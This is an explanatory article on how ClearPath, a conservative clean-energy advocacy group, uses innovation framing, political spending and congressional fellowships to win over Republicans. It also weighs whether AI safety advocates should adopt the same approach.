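# ClearPath and the innovation argument: how conservative clean-energy advocacy works, and whether it suits AI safety

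## Why some Republicans began to argue for clean energy as innovation

ClearPath is an American nonprofit that tries to persuade Republicans to support clean energy. Jay Faison, a Republican businessman, founded it with money from the sale of his audio-visual company. Its staff argue for nuclear power, hydropower, natural gas, research, and carbon capture (trapping carbon dioxide before it reaches the air and storing it). They oppose emissions mandates, which are legal requirements to cut greenhouse gas emissions or use a set share of clean energy. Faison does not ask his party to worry about global warming first. "We don't need to agree on climate to agree on conservative clean energy," he said in *Can Republicans learn to love clean energy?*, a March 2016 article in The Christian Science Monitor.

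Some people who work on the dangers of advanced AI now similarly present safety to conservatives as good engineering, or as a way to stay ahead of China. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on what the approach achieved and gave up in energy policy, and on why Faison and others thought the ordinary climate argument had stopped working on Republicans.

### The bill that split the parties

The parties already differed on climate in the early 2000s, but much less than they do now. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed rising temperatures on human pollution, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* By March 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%. John McCain, the Republican senator who ran for president in 2008, co-sponsored bills to cap emissions, but they never came close to passing. The 2003 version got 43 Senate votes and the 2005 version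 got 38, according to *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013).

When Barack Obama took office in 2009, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups thought a deal was close on cap and trade, a policy that economists liked and some Republicans had backed. Under cap and trade, the government sets a ceiling on total emissions, issues permits that add up to it, and lowers it over time. Each company must hold enough permits to cover its emissions, and companies can trade them, so a firm that can cut emissions cheaply can sell its spare permits to one that can't. The American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey after its two Democratic sponsors, would have cut covered emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050, according to the EPA (2016), the federal pollution regulator. Opponents called the bill an enormous tax, though the Congressional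 Budget Office (2009), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put its average net cost at about $175 per household in 2020.

The bill passed the House on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. It never reached a vote in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 members to end debate. Democrats from coal states were reluctant, so the sponsors needed Republican votes, and by July 2010 they had none.

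In between, the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and federal spending, had sprung up in early 2009. Its voters and funders went after Republicans who compromised, using primaries, the low-turnout elections in which a party picks its candidates. Mike Castle of Delaware, one of the eight Republicans who had voted for the bill, lost his Senate primary in 2010.

Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman, also lost his seat, although he had voted against cap and trade. He had angered voters by saying that climate change was real and proposing to cut payroll taxes and tax carbon dioxide by the same amount. In *Bob Inglis* (Breslow, 2012), an interview with the documentary programme Frontline, he described a campaign event at which a Christian radio host asked him, yes or no, whether humans were changing the climate. He said yes, and a crowd of two or three hundred booed him. His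 vote against the Iraq troop surge, his support for an immigration plan that might have included a path to citizenship, and a deep recession in his district may also have contributed to his defeat. But Inglis himself ranked his position on climate as his most lasting heresy.

Skocpol thinks the recession explains less of the collapse than environmentalists like to believe, since Congress passed health reform in the same slump. The comparison is a little unfair to the climate campaigners, because health reform did not divide coal-state Democrats from the rest in the same way. Her account of what came next is harder to dispute. After the 2012 election, all but about half a dozen House Republicans represented Republican-majority districts, so they had to fear challenges only from their right. Party leaders had also realized that Republicans would get no credit for helping Obama succeed. A Republican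 who took up climate could lose a seat over it and had almost nothing to gain.

Republican voters have since given lawmakers no more reason to speak up about climate change. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 6% of Republicans worried "a great deal" about global warming, the lowest figure on record. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans think the federal government does too little about it. Republicans' lack of concern is probably partly self-reinforcing. Skocpol cites work by the sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, who tracked public concern quarterly from 2002. They found that politicians' statements and votes affected it more than anything else they measured, while extreme weather and science news had no significant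 effect. If voters follow their own party's politicians, the party's silence makes its voters care less, and those voters then punish politicians who speak up.

Republicans still had some room to talk about energy, as long as they did not begin with climate. Kennedy and Pula found that 48% of Republicans under 30 want the government to do more, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. ClearPath's own 2016 polling, which should be read as an advocate's, found that 72% of Republicans favoured speeding up clean energy.

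### Make dirty energy dearer, or make clean energy cheaper

Economists usually sort climate policies into two types, and much of the debate about ClearPath is over whether one can substitute for the other.

One group of climate policies limits the emissions of a power company that burns coal, or puts a price on them. A cap requires the company to hold a permit for every tonne it emits, and a carbon tax charges it per tonne. Coal power then costs more, so the company burns gas instead, builds wind farms or captures its carbon, whichever is cheapest. A mandate gives the company less choice. It might require the company to get a fifth of its electricity from renewable sources, and Waxman-Markey included a similar rule alongside its cap. Under all these policies the company must act or pay, and some of the cost reaches its customers.

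The other kind of policy leaves the coal plant alone and spends public money on its competitors. The government might fund laboratory work on a new kind of reactor, share the cost of building the first one (a demonstration project), and then pay a tax credit for each unit of electricity that later reactors sell. The company that owns the coal plant doesn't have to do anything, and it switches only if the new reactor ends up cheaper than coal.

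The standard economic view is that a country should both put a price on carbon emissions and fund research. The Congressional Budget Office's *Evaluating the Role of Prices and R&D in Reducing Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (2006) explains why. In an unregulated market, people who burn fossil fuels don't pay for the damage, so they burn too much. A price on emissions fixes this. Firms also do too little research, because others learn from their inventions and they can't keep all the benefit. Public research money fixes that. Funding research alone misses the cheap emissions cuts available today, which raises the total cost. The agency also warned that some inventions would go unused. Carbon capture, for example, will always cost more than releasing the gas, so a company has no reason to install it unless someone makes emitting expensive or pays for the equipment.

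That is a serious objection to relying on innovation alone, but it compares the second family with an ideal carbon price, which Congress was not offering. ClearPath's defence rests partly on that political limit. Rich Powell, its executive director at the time, told the Senate Budget Committee that policy had to be politically realistic, and that the global nature of the problem called for a focus on innovation. The budget agency had already found that American cuts alone would have little effect on the climate, while cheaper technology could lower the cost of cutting emissions in other countries too. ClearPath's defence also rests on the tax credit, which pays companies to use equipment they would otherwise ignore. Like a carbon price, the credit gives companies a reason to cut emissions, but taxpayers fund it and it lasts only as long as Congress keeps paying.

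Some conservatives have wanted to tax carbon, while others have wanted to make clean energy cheaper. Republicans for Environmental Protection, which dates from 1995, preceded ClearPath, and Euronews (2018) counted roughly a dozen national conservative and libertarian groups working on proposals against global warming. George Shultz and Henry Paulson, both former Republican cabinet secretaries, wanted a carbon tax. So did Inglis, who set up a group after his defeat to promote the idea to conservatives. He disliked both mandates, which he said were clumsy, and tax incentives, which he said were "most often fickle. They expire." Faison told the Monitor, "We think we need to make clean energy more affordable," rather than make traditional energy more expensive.

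ClearPath's slogan for the Congress that began in 2025 was "innovation over regulation and markets over mandates". "Markets over mandates" is slightly misleading, because ClearPath's programme relies heavily on public money and leaves out a carbon tax, which is about as market-based as climate policy gets. The programme reliably avoids making anyone pay more for fossil fuel.

### Two things that people call framing

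Framing means choosing which side of a subject to show an audience. Innovation framing presents a policy as a way to build better and cheaper technology, and plays down any limits or duties it imposes. National-strength framing presents the policy as a way for the United States to stay ahead of rivals, above all China. Advocates often combine the two.

Sometimes, though, an advocate keeps the policy and changes only the description. Inglis did this with his carbon tax. He said it would create wealth and jobs, free the country from imported oil, and clean the air, so a listener who doubted the science could support it for the first two reasons alone. Environmental groups had tried the same thing during the cap-and-trade fight, when consultants told them to talk about green jobs and foreign oil and to avoid mentioning global warming. Even the formal title of the Waxman-Markey bill put "clean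 energy jobs" and "energy independence" ahead of pollution. The bill would still have capped emissions, and opponents easily recognized that.

At other times an advocate picks a different policy because the audience will accept it, as when one drops the cap and asks for reactor research. A quick way to tell whether the policy or only its description has changed is to compare the text of the bills and ignore the speeches.

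Inglis offered a reason to expect that changing the policy works better than rewording it. He thought people who dread a solution find it easiest to decide that there is no problem: "Dismissing the science becomes a way of getting around changing my life." Psychologists call this solution aversion and have tested it in experiments. If he was right, describing the same policy in new words won't help much, but a policy people like may let them admit the problem. However, the policy they like may do less to solve it.

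ClearPath works on both policy and branding, sometimes in one job. When Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, wanted to throw out his predecessor's "climate plan" and make the state a leader in energy innovation, ClearPath advised his office on "policy recommendations, branding and rollout", according to ClearPath Action's *A Trusted Partner For Conservative Clean Energy*. Judging whether Nevada gained or lost by the change requires looking at the policies, not the new label. The phrase "clean energy" can also be unclear, since ClearPath counts natural gas as clean energy and many environmentalists would not.

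### Charity, lobby, super PAC

American law does not let one organisation do everything an advocate might want, so advocates often set up several. The main one is usually a charity, called a 501(c)(3) after its section of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. It does research, publishes, and holds briefings. ClearPath says its charity "educates policymakers", the standard phrase for what the law allows.

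A 501(c)(4) advocacy nonprofit often operates alongside it. Gifts to the 501(c)(4) are not tax-deductible, but it can lobby for bills without limit and do some election work, as long as elections are not its main business. It generally does not have to name its donors publicly. Faison's 501(c)(4) is ClearPath Action.

ClearPath Action Fund is a super PAC, so it can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must report its donors and may not give money to candidates or plan its advertising with them. It reports that 13 of the 15 Republicans it endorsed in 2020 won, but they were sitting members, who usually win. One Republican it backed as a clean energy leader was Fred Upton of Michigan. After the 2010 election, with the chair of the House energy committee at stake, Upton had disowned his earlier statements that climate change was a serious problem and joined lawsuits to stop the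 EPA from regulating greenhouse gases. The fund evidently judged members by what they would do for energy technology, even if they had opposed climate regulation.

Election money helps decide who sits in Congress, but what members do there depends heavily on their staff. A member of the House may employ up to 18 permanent aides, who handle everything from lost pension cheques to the press. Only a few of them work on legislation, and each covers many subjects, so the person who advises a congressman on nuclear power may also cover farming and veterans' affairs. These aides meet lobbyists, suggest which bills to sign on to, write questions for hearings, and tell the member how to vote on matters the member has not had time to study. Committees have their own, more specialised staff, who draft bills and negotiate them line by line with the other party.

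Many aides are young, and many leave within a few years. An outside group that can supply a good memo at the right time, or a trained person to join the staff, can therefore have a large effect on a subject that few voters follow. ClearPath Action offers both to congressional and other offices, and invites them to "Hire a fellow for your office!"

### Why people worried about AI want conservative recruits

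Most people who work on the severe risks of AI are not conservatives, judging by a survey of researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. This puts them at a disadvantage in Washington, where the president is a Republican, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Republican aides are more likely to trust a colleague than a visitor from a movement that mostly votes the other way. Once voters saw climate as the other side's cause, evidence did little to win them back, and the same could happen with AI. So it makes sense to look for allies on the right early, and ClearPath is an obvious group to copy. But AI safety advocates may copy the second kind of framing while believing it is the first, and gain allies but end up with a weaker policy. For both energy and AI, four questions help distinguish the two: whom the argument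 brought in, what it got enacted, what it left out, and whether the result lasted.

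## How Jay Faison founded ClearPath and moved it to Washington

Faison worked in the home-cinema business before he turned to climate policy. He grew up in Charlotte, North Carolina, and first worked for a government contractor that sold the assets of failed savings banks. He found the rules for those sales absurd, and he traces his belief in small government to them. After business school he tried, without much success, to build a Blockbuster video franchise in Portugal. He then started a home-technology business that grew into SnapAV, which supplies speakers, screens, cables and security cameras to the companies that install them in houses.

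Faison (2016) explained how he founded ClearPath in an essay for its website, because people kept asking why he was doing this and some found it suspicious. He wrote that about four years earlier he had wanted a change. He persuaded his colleagues to sell SnapAV to a large private equity firm, moved most of his earnings into a foundation and became a full-time philanthropist. His daughter picked the name ClearPath. He didn't name the buyer or give the date, but according to PE Professional's *Hellman & Friedman Acquires SnapAV* (2017), the investment firm General Atlantic bought into SnapAV in June 2013. InfluenceWatch, a website on which the conservative Capital Research Center profiles advocacy groups, dates the sale to 2015, which is too late because the foundation already had the money in 2014.

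### What the 175 million dollars was

Reports of Faison's gift vary between $165 million and $175 million. The foundation's tax return for 2014, summarised by InfluenceWatch, lists $165.6 million in income, all of it from gifts. Gardner (2015) reported for Reuters, in *Republican Pours Money Into U.S. Climate, Clean Energy Foundation*, that Faison was also giving $10 million to a related political nonprofit. The $175 million figure is therefore roughly what he committed to the two together.

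Most of the money was in the charity, Faison said in an interview for PJ Media's *Republican Philanthropist GOP Should Embrace Conservative Clean Energy* (2016), although many people had taken the larger number for an election budget. He said he had so far raised about $2 million for election spending. The charity's money was an endowment rather than a budget for a short campaign. The foundation spent $17 million in 2015 and $12.7 million in 2016, and it still had about $100 million in assets at the end of 2023, according to Cause IQ's *2040 Foundation*, a summary of its tax filings under its present name.

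### An argument that does not need agreement on climate

Faison's best memories of his father were of hunting and fishing in the South Carolina Lowcountry, where he saw how fragile nature could be. Faison, a Republican, also thought his party had once led on the environment. He cited Theodore Roosevelt's national parks, Ronald Reagan's work on the ozone hole and George W. Bush's policies on energy efficiency and nuclear power, and complained that conservatives had since ceded the subject to the left. He called climate change "a problem we should solve" and refused to apologise for thinking so. In July 2015 he also told E&E News that the issue would help Republicans with young, female and Hispanic voters, who might otherwise choose Democrats.

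Like Powell, Faison began his case to other conservatives with the global nature of climate change. He concluded that the United States should work on solutions it can sell abroad. In his 2019 *Testimony before the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee*, he said the expected growth in emissions from developing Asian countries would by mid-century cancel out a complete decarbonisation of the American economy. He told the senators they could either bet on China and India closing newly built coal plants at the expense of growth, or develop and export equipment to clean those plants up.

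He then repeated that Republicans need not agree on climate to back such technology, and cited bills in Congress as proof. The House had unanimously passed a bill on advanced nuclear power. In the Senate, James Inhofe, a Republican famous for dismissing climate science, was working on similar legislation with Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who wanted strong action on climate. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, was co-sponsoring a bill on carbon capture.

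Faison blamed the left for Republicans' avoidance of the subject. He said it had proposed big-government solutions and large subsidies for wind and solar power, "hogged the microphone" and scared conservatives off. He also thought it had started to treat wind and solar as goals in themselves rather than as two of the available tools.

Faison concluded that conservatives should instead offer cheaper clean energy. He wrote that the great energy transitions of the past came from better, cheaper technologies beating older ones in the market, not from government mandates. Like Bill Gates, he thought the technologies needed for the next transition did not exist yet. He blamed regulation for part of the delay and complained that the "impossible" licensing process for reactors was driving nuclear inventors to China. He admitted he had no master plan, since nobody can predict which inventions will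 work.

The claim about agreement is true but limited. A senator who thinks warming is a hoax and one who thinks it is an emergency can both vote for reactor research. They can't agree on how much to spend or how soon coal plants should close, because those answers depend on how much damage they expect from warming. So Faison's argument can produce a list of projects that everyone likes, but it gives no way to tell whether they are enough.

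His history of energy transitions also leaves out the government's role in the shale boom, which he described to the Senate himself. He credited the switch from coal to shale gas, the most recent transition, with a 28% fall in emissions between 2005 and 2017. He attributed the boom to decades of research partnerships with the Department of Energy and a $10 billion tax credit. Shale gas won in the market only after taxpayers had helped to develop it, which is a good argument for public research money but not for small government.

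### Four areas and six principles

Faison wrote that his team studied energy policy "from all angles" and settled on nuclear power, hydropower, clean fossil fuel technologies and innovation. In March 2016, ClearPath launched a platform built on these four areas. ExchangeMonitor's *Conservative Entrepreneur Launches Clean Energy Campaign* (2016) lists the six principles behind them: free markets, small government, innovation, energy security, lower pollution and cost-benefit analysis. Neither list mentions climate, though "lower pollution" comes close. Alongside the platform, Faison objected that relicensing an existing dam or nuclear plant could take ten years and that the United States ranked 11th in energy research.

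The list did not include wind or solar power. Morning Consult's *Conservative Clean Energy Guru Will Help Vulnerable Republicans* reported that Faison would leave them to liberal environmentalists and focus on measures that conservatives could accept more easily. At the launch nine months earlier, Gardner had described a foundation that would explain climate science and the business opportunities in solar energy to centrist Republicans. Faison had since dropped climate science from his pitch and no longer promoted solar power.

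### From online education to Congress

Faison changed his method over the same months. In June 2015 he planned to reach the public through social media, online advertising, state and national digital advocacy, and grants, according to AllSides' *Republican pledges $175 million to push party on climate* (2015), which reprints the opening of Politico's story on the launch. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported a budget of $40 million through 2016.

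Both sides had doubts about this. Washington Monthly, a liberal magazine, welcomed a Republican donor who cared about the planet but wished such people would spend their money on something other than advertising. Eli Lehrer, a founder of the free-market think tank R Street, raised a more damaging objection in comments reprinted in R Street's *Republican pledges $175 million to push party on climate*. He thought many Republican primary voters weren't denying anything. "They just don't care that much," he said, and he included himself. If Lehrer was right, better information would change few votes.

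By September 2016 Faison had conceded that clean energy was a low priority for most voters. He described the original ClearPath as "a mainly content-based online public education effort" and said he had expanded it to deal with Washington. "Politics drives policy," he wrote, and policy drives the heavily regulated energy system. If licensing rules, tax credits and research budgets decide what companies build, a few hundred people in Washington have more influence on the outcome than several million on Facebook.

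ClearPath opened its Washington office that spring, with room for four to six employees. Faison hired Zak Baig to run it. Baig had been a staff director for Senator David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, and already knew how Republican committees worked. At the same time, Faison announced a $1 million digital advertising campaign. One of its lines was "The liberals have misled you. Clean energy is conservative." The adverts ran online, like the earlier ones, but were now aimed at Congress. Faison also promised not to run negative advertising against other Republicans, even those who denied that the climate was changing.

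The foundation's spending also shifted from grants to staff. In its first year it spent $800,000 on salaries and gave away more than $8 million in grants, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Filling a Void on the Right* (2020). By 2017 salaries were $2.7 million and grants $4.8 million, and by early 2020 a staff of 15 was doing ClearPath's own policy analysis, polling and advocacy. Outsiders can't trace most of the grants because ClearPath sent them through donor-advised funds, accounts at a larger charity that pays out money on the donor's advice and need not reveal which donor's money went where. Rich Powell told the Chronicle that the recipients included conservative think tanks working on nuclear regulation.

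### The candidates

In July 2015 Faison gave $500,000 of his own money to a super PAC supporting Kelly Ayotte, a Republican senator from New Hampshire whom he saw as a leader on climate, as Cama (2015) reported for The Hill. The following year he set up his own super PAC. He wanted to show his party that "clean energy wins races" and make the subject safe for Republicans to discuss, according to an interview quoted in DeSmog's *Republican Climate Activist Funding Environmentally Conscious Conservatives*.

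The super PAC raised $4.4 million for the 2016 elections, about a fortieth of the $175 million in the headlines, and spent nearly all of it, according to the federal filings collected in ProPublica's *Clearpath Action, Inc*. It supported three senators (Ayotte, Rob Portman of Ohio and Richard Burr of North Carolina) and twelve members of the House, including Fred Upton, Elise Stefanik and Carlos Curbelo. All fifteen were incumbents, and thirteen won reelection. Ayotte lost by a tiny margin, and Representative Bob Dold of Illinois also lost.

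*Election investment payoff poles apart for Faison, Steyer* (Yachnin, 2016) compared this with the record of Tom Steyer, a Californian billionaire who had spent more than $67 million that cycle on candidates who favoured climate action, mostly Democrats. Three of the six Senate candidates Steyer backed lost, as did Hillary Clinton. The comparison makes Faison look better than it should, because those three were challenging sitting Republicans, two of whom ClearPath was supporting.

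It is also hard to credit the wins to clean energy, because ClearPath's adverts promoted its candidates on other grounds too. Its September adverts had titles such as "A Vote for Elise Stefanik is a Vote for Clean Energy", but by October the group was also praising its candidates for working with the other party. On 21 October it posted an advert for each of the fifteen under the title "keeps America safe". Faison told Yachnin that ClearPath had tested its messages on voters, with a control group who saw no adverts, which is the right way to find out what worked. He was less careful in estimating how many voters the issue could move, counting 29.8 million prospective clean energy voters in September and roughly 15 million in November.

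Most of these members soon left Congress. Five of the eleven House members who had won in 2016, including Curbelo and Coffman, lost their seats in the 2018 midterms, when voters turned against the president's party.

The super PAC's spending fell for several years. ProPublica lists $2.1 million for the 2018 cycle, and its *Clearpath Action Fund, Inc* lists $1.8 million for 2020. The group also began to spend more on primaries in safe seats. ProPublica's *Clearpath Action Fund, Inc. Independent Expenditures* lists $1.35 million in independent spending for 2024, of which $486,000 supported John Curtis, a Utah congressman running for the Senate. The group spent all $486,000 before the June primary, and Curtis won the seat. Spending more on primaries was sensible, given how Mike Castle had lost in 2010. It also led ClearPath to break its promise about negative advertising in a small way, by spending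 $16,662 on messages against Jerrod Sessler, a Republican running against Representative Dan Newhouse in Washington state.

In 2026 the same approach failed with a more prominent ally, Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. ClearPath Action Fund's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that the super PAC had spent $621,940 on his re-election by mid-March, but he came third in the May primary. *Cassidy, a force in energy policy, ousted in primary* (Cama, 2026) reports that President Trump had endorsed a rival and had wanted Cassidy out since the senator voted to convict him at his 2021 impeachment trial. Energy seems to have had little to do with the result. A group that works only through Republicans will lose allies in quarrels like this one, however well it argues for nuclear power. The fund's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that by the end of July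 it had spent $2.15 million that year and had $1.48 million left.

Faison seems to have paid for most of this himself. *People Have Given To*, a page in LittleSis' database of political and business connections, lists $10.3 million in donations from him to the super PAC.

### Who pays for ClearPath and who runs it

ClearPath's charitable arm depends on Faison much less than it did. ClearPath now operates through a newer charity, ClearPath Inc., whose tax filings start in 2018. Faison's original foundation is now the 2040 Foundation, and he is its president. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Clearpath Inc*.

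| Year | Income ($ million) | Spending ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| 2021 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| 2022 | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| 2024 | 18.4 | 14.6 |

Almost all of ClearPath's income comes from donations. In 2023 Faison's 2040 Foundation gave it $1.32 million, about 12% of what it received that year. Faison's real share may be larger, because his foundation also put $7.4 million into a donor-advised fund, which could have passed some of that money to ClearPath. The filings don't name the other donors, because charities don't have to publish their names. Still, other people are probably paying for most of ClearPath's work, and the group Faison started as his own project could now survive without him.

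ClearPath spent about $7.7 million on pay in 2024, more than half of its total spending. Little of its work legally counts as lobbying. InfluenceWatch found only $30,000 of reported lobbying spending in 2018 and $40,000 in 2019. ClearPath mostly employs people who know energy policy and Republican offices, and some of them teach others what they know.

The new charity's filings do not list Faison as a director or officer. Powell, who had worked on energy at the consultancy McKinsey, led the charity from the start, first as executive director and then as chief executive. In May 2024 Jeremy Harrell, who had run ClearPath's policy work and later its strategy, replaced him without changing the organization's direction. Powell stayed on the board.

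### Critics on the right and the left

Some conservatives thought ClearPath was smuggling climate policy into their party. The Daily Caller News Foundation's report on the launch said Faison wanted a Republican party eager "to impose policies". InfluenceWatch calls him a climate activist and says ClearPath aims to spread "global warming and anti-fossil fuel policies" among Republicans. It notes that the group celebrated a large rise in the Department of Energy's research budget and wanted Garret Graves of Louisiana, rather than the climate sceptic Jim Sensenbrenner, as the party's choice for a new House climate committee. Graves got the post. A ClearPath spokesman replied that it was primarily a "clean energy, not a climate, organization".

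The critics were right that climate was one of Faison's motives, but he never hid it. He opened his 2019 Senate testimony with the wildfires in California and the government's latest climate assessment, which he called "deeply sobering". Powell told the Chronicle that he had acknowledged at each of five recent hearings that the climate problem was real and severe. The spokesman's answer was therefore a little evasive. The "anti-fossil fuel" charge is weaker, because ClearPath promotes natural gas and wants coal plants to stay open with carbon capture.

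Environmentalists objected that the programme was too small. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a large environmental group, said his organisation's work with ClearPath to push for research money had been effective. But he described the 2018 laws, which Powell was proud of, as baby steps. Research was "a building block in a climate strategy", he told the Chronicle, and the country would not solve the problem without emissions limits that fell to zero. Powell answered that ClearPath worked only on energy solutions and that government often stood in the way of new clean energy.

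Powell's answer doesn't really meet the objection, since licensing reactors faster does nothing about a coal plant already running. Faison's point about Asia is a better reply, but the Congressional Budget Office's warning applies there too, because a coal plant in India has no more reason than one in Ohio to pay extra for carbon capture. Faison seems to have seen this difficulty. He told senators about NET Power, which had demonstrated a new kind of gas plant, and predicted that the plant could capture all its emissions at effectively no extra cost. His answer to Doniger depends on such technologies becoming as cheap as he hoped.

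## How ClearPath recruits and trains Republican staff

ClearPath hires people who have worked for Republican lawmakers and pays others to go and work for them. Faison had decided by 2016 that policy drives the energy system, so it makes sense that his group cares who writes it. "In DC, people are policy," said Andrea Steiner, the chief operating officer, when ClearPath (2024) announced a formal programme to place young conservatives in Congress. ClearPath saw a "significant talent gap" among conservative staff and wanted to fill it before that year's election reshuffled Congress, the Department of Energy and the White House.

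### Hiring from Republican offices

Jeremy Harrell, the chief executive, advised Republican leaders in Congress for more than a decade before he joined ClearPath in 2017, according to his biography at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute. Several of his colleagues also worked for Republicans in government before joining. In 2023 ClearPath hired a veteran of the Trump White House as its chief of staff. In the first four months of 2024, according to ClearPath's *Press Releases*, it hired the former staff director of the House science committee's energy subcommittee and the former legislative director of Bill Johnson, an Ohio Republican.

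A former legislative director knows which members are looking for an energy bill to sponsor and which committee aide will object to it, and can get former colleagues on the phone. Federal law limits these contacts slightly. For a year after leaving, senior House aides may not try to influence the office they worked for, and senior Senate aides may not try to influence anyone in the Senate.

ClearPath also recruits from federal agencies. In July 2026 it hired Scott Prutting from the Federal Permitting Improvement Steering Council, which coordinates federal approvals for large building projects, to lead its work on permitting. Prutting had handled the council's relations with Congress. At the time, lawmakers were trying to finish a bill to speed up energy permits, and ClearPath was supporting most of the Republican and bipartisan proposals, according to *Clean energy group hires permitting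 leader* (Cama, 2026).

Some ClearPath staff come from outside politics. Lisa Epifani, the head of policy since December 2024, previously ran government affairs at X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, according to ClearPath Action's newsletter archive, *How can Republicans win over swing voters in tough elections?* ClearPath's *News* lists earlier hires including a former ExxonMobil engineer and a former Tesla analyst. ClearPath wants to advise Congress on how to fund carbon capture, so it needs some people who understand the equipment.

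### Field trips for people who already work in Congress

The Clean Energy Innovation Academy, which ClearPath started in 2020, is for current Capitol Hill aides. Since 2024, its main activity seems to have been travel. On ClearPath's website, Sollazzo and Carpenter (2024) described an ongoing series on "conservative clean energy technology and policy" and reported on its third trip, to Washington State in August 2024.

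Eight Senate aides visited a working nuclear plant, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. The photo caption in the newsletter from ClearPath Action (2024) lists seven ClearPath employees, including Harrell, almost one for each aide. ClearPath reaches more people with briefings. The month before, it had joined a trade association of oil and gas producers to brief more than 40 aides on the advantages of American natural gas, according to an earlier newsletter from ClearPath Action (2024). But an aide will probably remember a few days of site visits, with someone on hand to answer questions, for longer than a briefing.

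The fourth trip, which Wetherbee and Houghtalen (2024) described that October, was to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. ClearPath has also taken aides to Cleveland and Illinois under the academy's name, and has led congressional delegations to Houston. In 2025 ten aides flew to Reykjavik and toured geothermal and hydropower plants, farms, and a facility that removes carbon dioxide from the air, according to ClearPath Action's year-end newsletter (2025). In June 2026 ClearPath Action took nine Senate aides, all working for Republicans, to Japan, where they saw energy infrastructure and met the American ambassador.

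These visits are useful to an energy aide. Iceland gets about 30% of its electricity from geothermal heat, and it is easier to write a sensible drilling bill after seeing a country that depends on drilling. But the hosts are mostly laboratories and companies that want federal money or easier permits, and nothing in the published itineraries suggests that anyone spoke for a carbon price or against the federal spending.

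Congress restricts trips like these. An aide may accept travel from a private group only if it relates to official work and the ethics committee of the House or Senate approves it beforehand. Lobbyists may not come along. The aide must then publicly disclose who paid and how much. The paperwork can be very detailed. The House file for a March 2025 retreat in Virginia run by Freedom Conservatism, another group on the right, lists the participants and a timetable that includes where to catch the bus. The National Academies' *Climate Crossroads Congressional Fellowship* also includes a similar trip for sitting aides, and its organisers say they designed it to comply with both chambers' ethics rules.

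### A year in a Republican office

The congressional fellowship goes further by supplying an aide. A fellow works full time for one year in the office of a Republican senator or representative, or for a committee or caucus. ClearPath pays the fellow, so the host gets extra help without using its own budget.

ClearPath had already been placing fellows in Congress informally before it launched the program. These fellows had worked for the Western Caucuses of both chambers, which are groups of mostly Western Republicans interested in land and energy, and for the House committee on the climate crisis. Cama (2024), in *Conservative clean energy group launches Congress fellowship program*, reported that ClearPath had placed five fellows by the formal launch and hoped to have 15 current or former fellows on Capitol Hill by the end of 2024. ClearPath doesn't seem to have published a count since,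 so it is unclear whether it met that goal.

ClearPath picks a candidate for a fellowship, matches the person to an office by skills and interests, and makes a conditional offer. The office then holds its own interview and can reject the candidate. Placement usually takes six to eight weeks from the offer, according to ClearPath's *Are you seeking career opportunities in clean energy policy?* Every host must be an office that already "advocates for conservative, clean policy solutions".

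In a recent job advertisement, ClearPath asked for a college degree, two to five years of closely related experience, and preferably some time in Congress or a government agency. It also required "a professional and personal commitment to ClearPath's mission and values". It offered health insurance, matching pension contributions on the first 5% of pay, and a "competitive salary", but gave no salary figure.

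Fellows may do routine work such as answering constituents' letters, sitting in hearings, writing memos and tracking bills. *Host a Congressional Fellow*, ClearPath's pitch to offices, compares a fellow to a "Swiss Army Knife" that can take phone calls one minute and write background for a committee hearing the next. Fellows may also do work closer to ClearPath's own interests, such as following the Department of Energy's research programmes and recommending improvements. ClearPath has also advertised a communications fellowship in the office of a Republican member of the House Conservative Climate Caucus. That fellow drafts talking points and opinion articles, arranges site visits and reaches out to other conservative organisations, and needs only one to three years of experience.

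An advocacy group can pay the person who writes a politician's talking points on its own subject, and arrangements like this are common in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists nearly a hundred outside programmes, whose sponsors include scientific societies, the armed forces, the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center on the left and American Moment on the right. In ClearPath's field, the Climate Solutions Foundation's *Congressional Fellowship* also places people who want to work on climate, and one of its fellows joined the New Democrats, a group of centrist House Democrats.

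The House Ethics Committee lets outside groups pay for fellows if the programme mainly educates the fellow, and it tells offices not to assign work that benefits the sponsor. This is probably why ClearPath's advertisements describe the job as "an educational opportunity to work temporarily in Congress". The American Political Science Association, which runs one of the oldest such programmes, has a similar rule in its *Fellowship FAQs*, which bar fellows from doing anything that conflicts with their role in the office.

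The rule is hard to apply to a group like ClearPath, which campaigns for the Department of Energy's research budget. A fellow who advises a senator on that budget may help ClearPath even if nobody asked for a favour. The senator still decides what to do with the advice and can see who paid for it. Voters generally don't have that information, which is a reason for host offices to publish the names of their fellows and sponsors.

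### Fellows and interns at ClearPath itself

ClearPath also takes on recent graduates as fellows in its own Washington office, again full time for one year. One fellow, Jackson Blackwell, told White (2025) that he worked on permitting, critical minerals and geothermal policy after a graduate degree in energy policy and international affairs. Interns are usually undergraduates who stay for a summer or a semester. ClearPath pays both fellows and interns.

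Fellows in Congress and fellows at ClearPath do some of their training together. White describes a three-day retreat in Chicago where they toured Argonne National Laboratory, including its nuclear research facilities and a supercomputer, and practised giving presentations. One session used Lego bricks to teach leadership.

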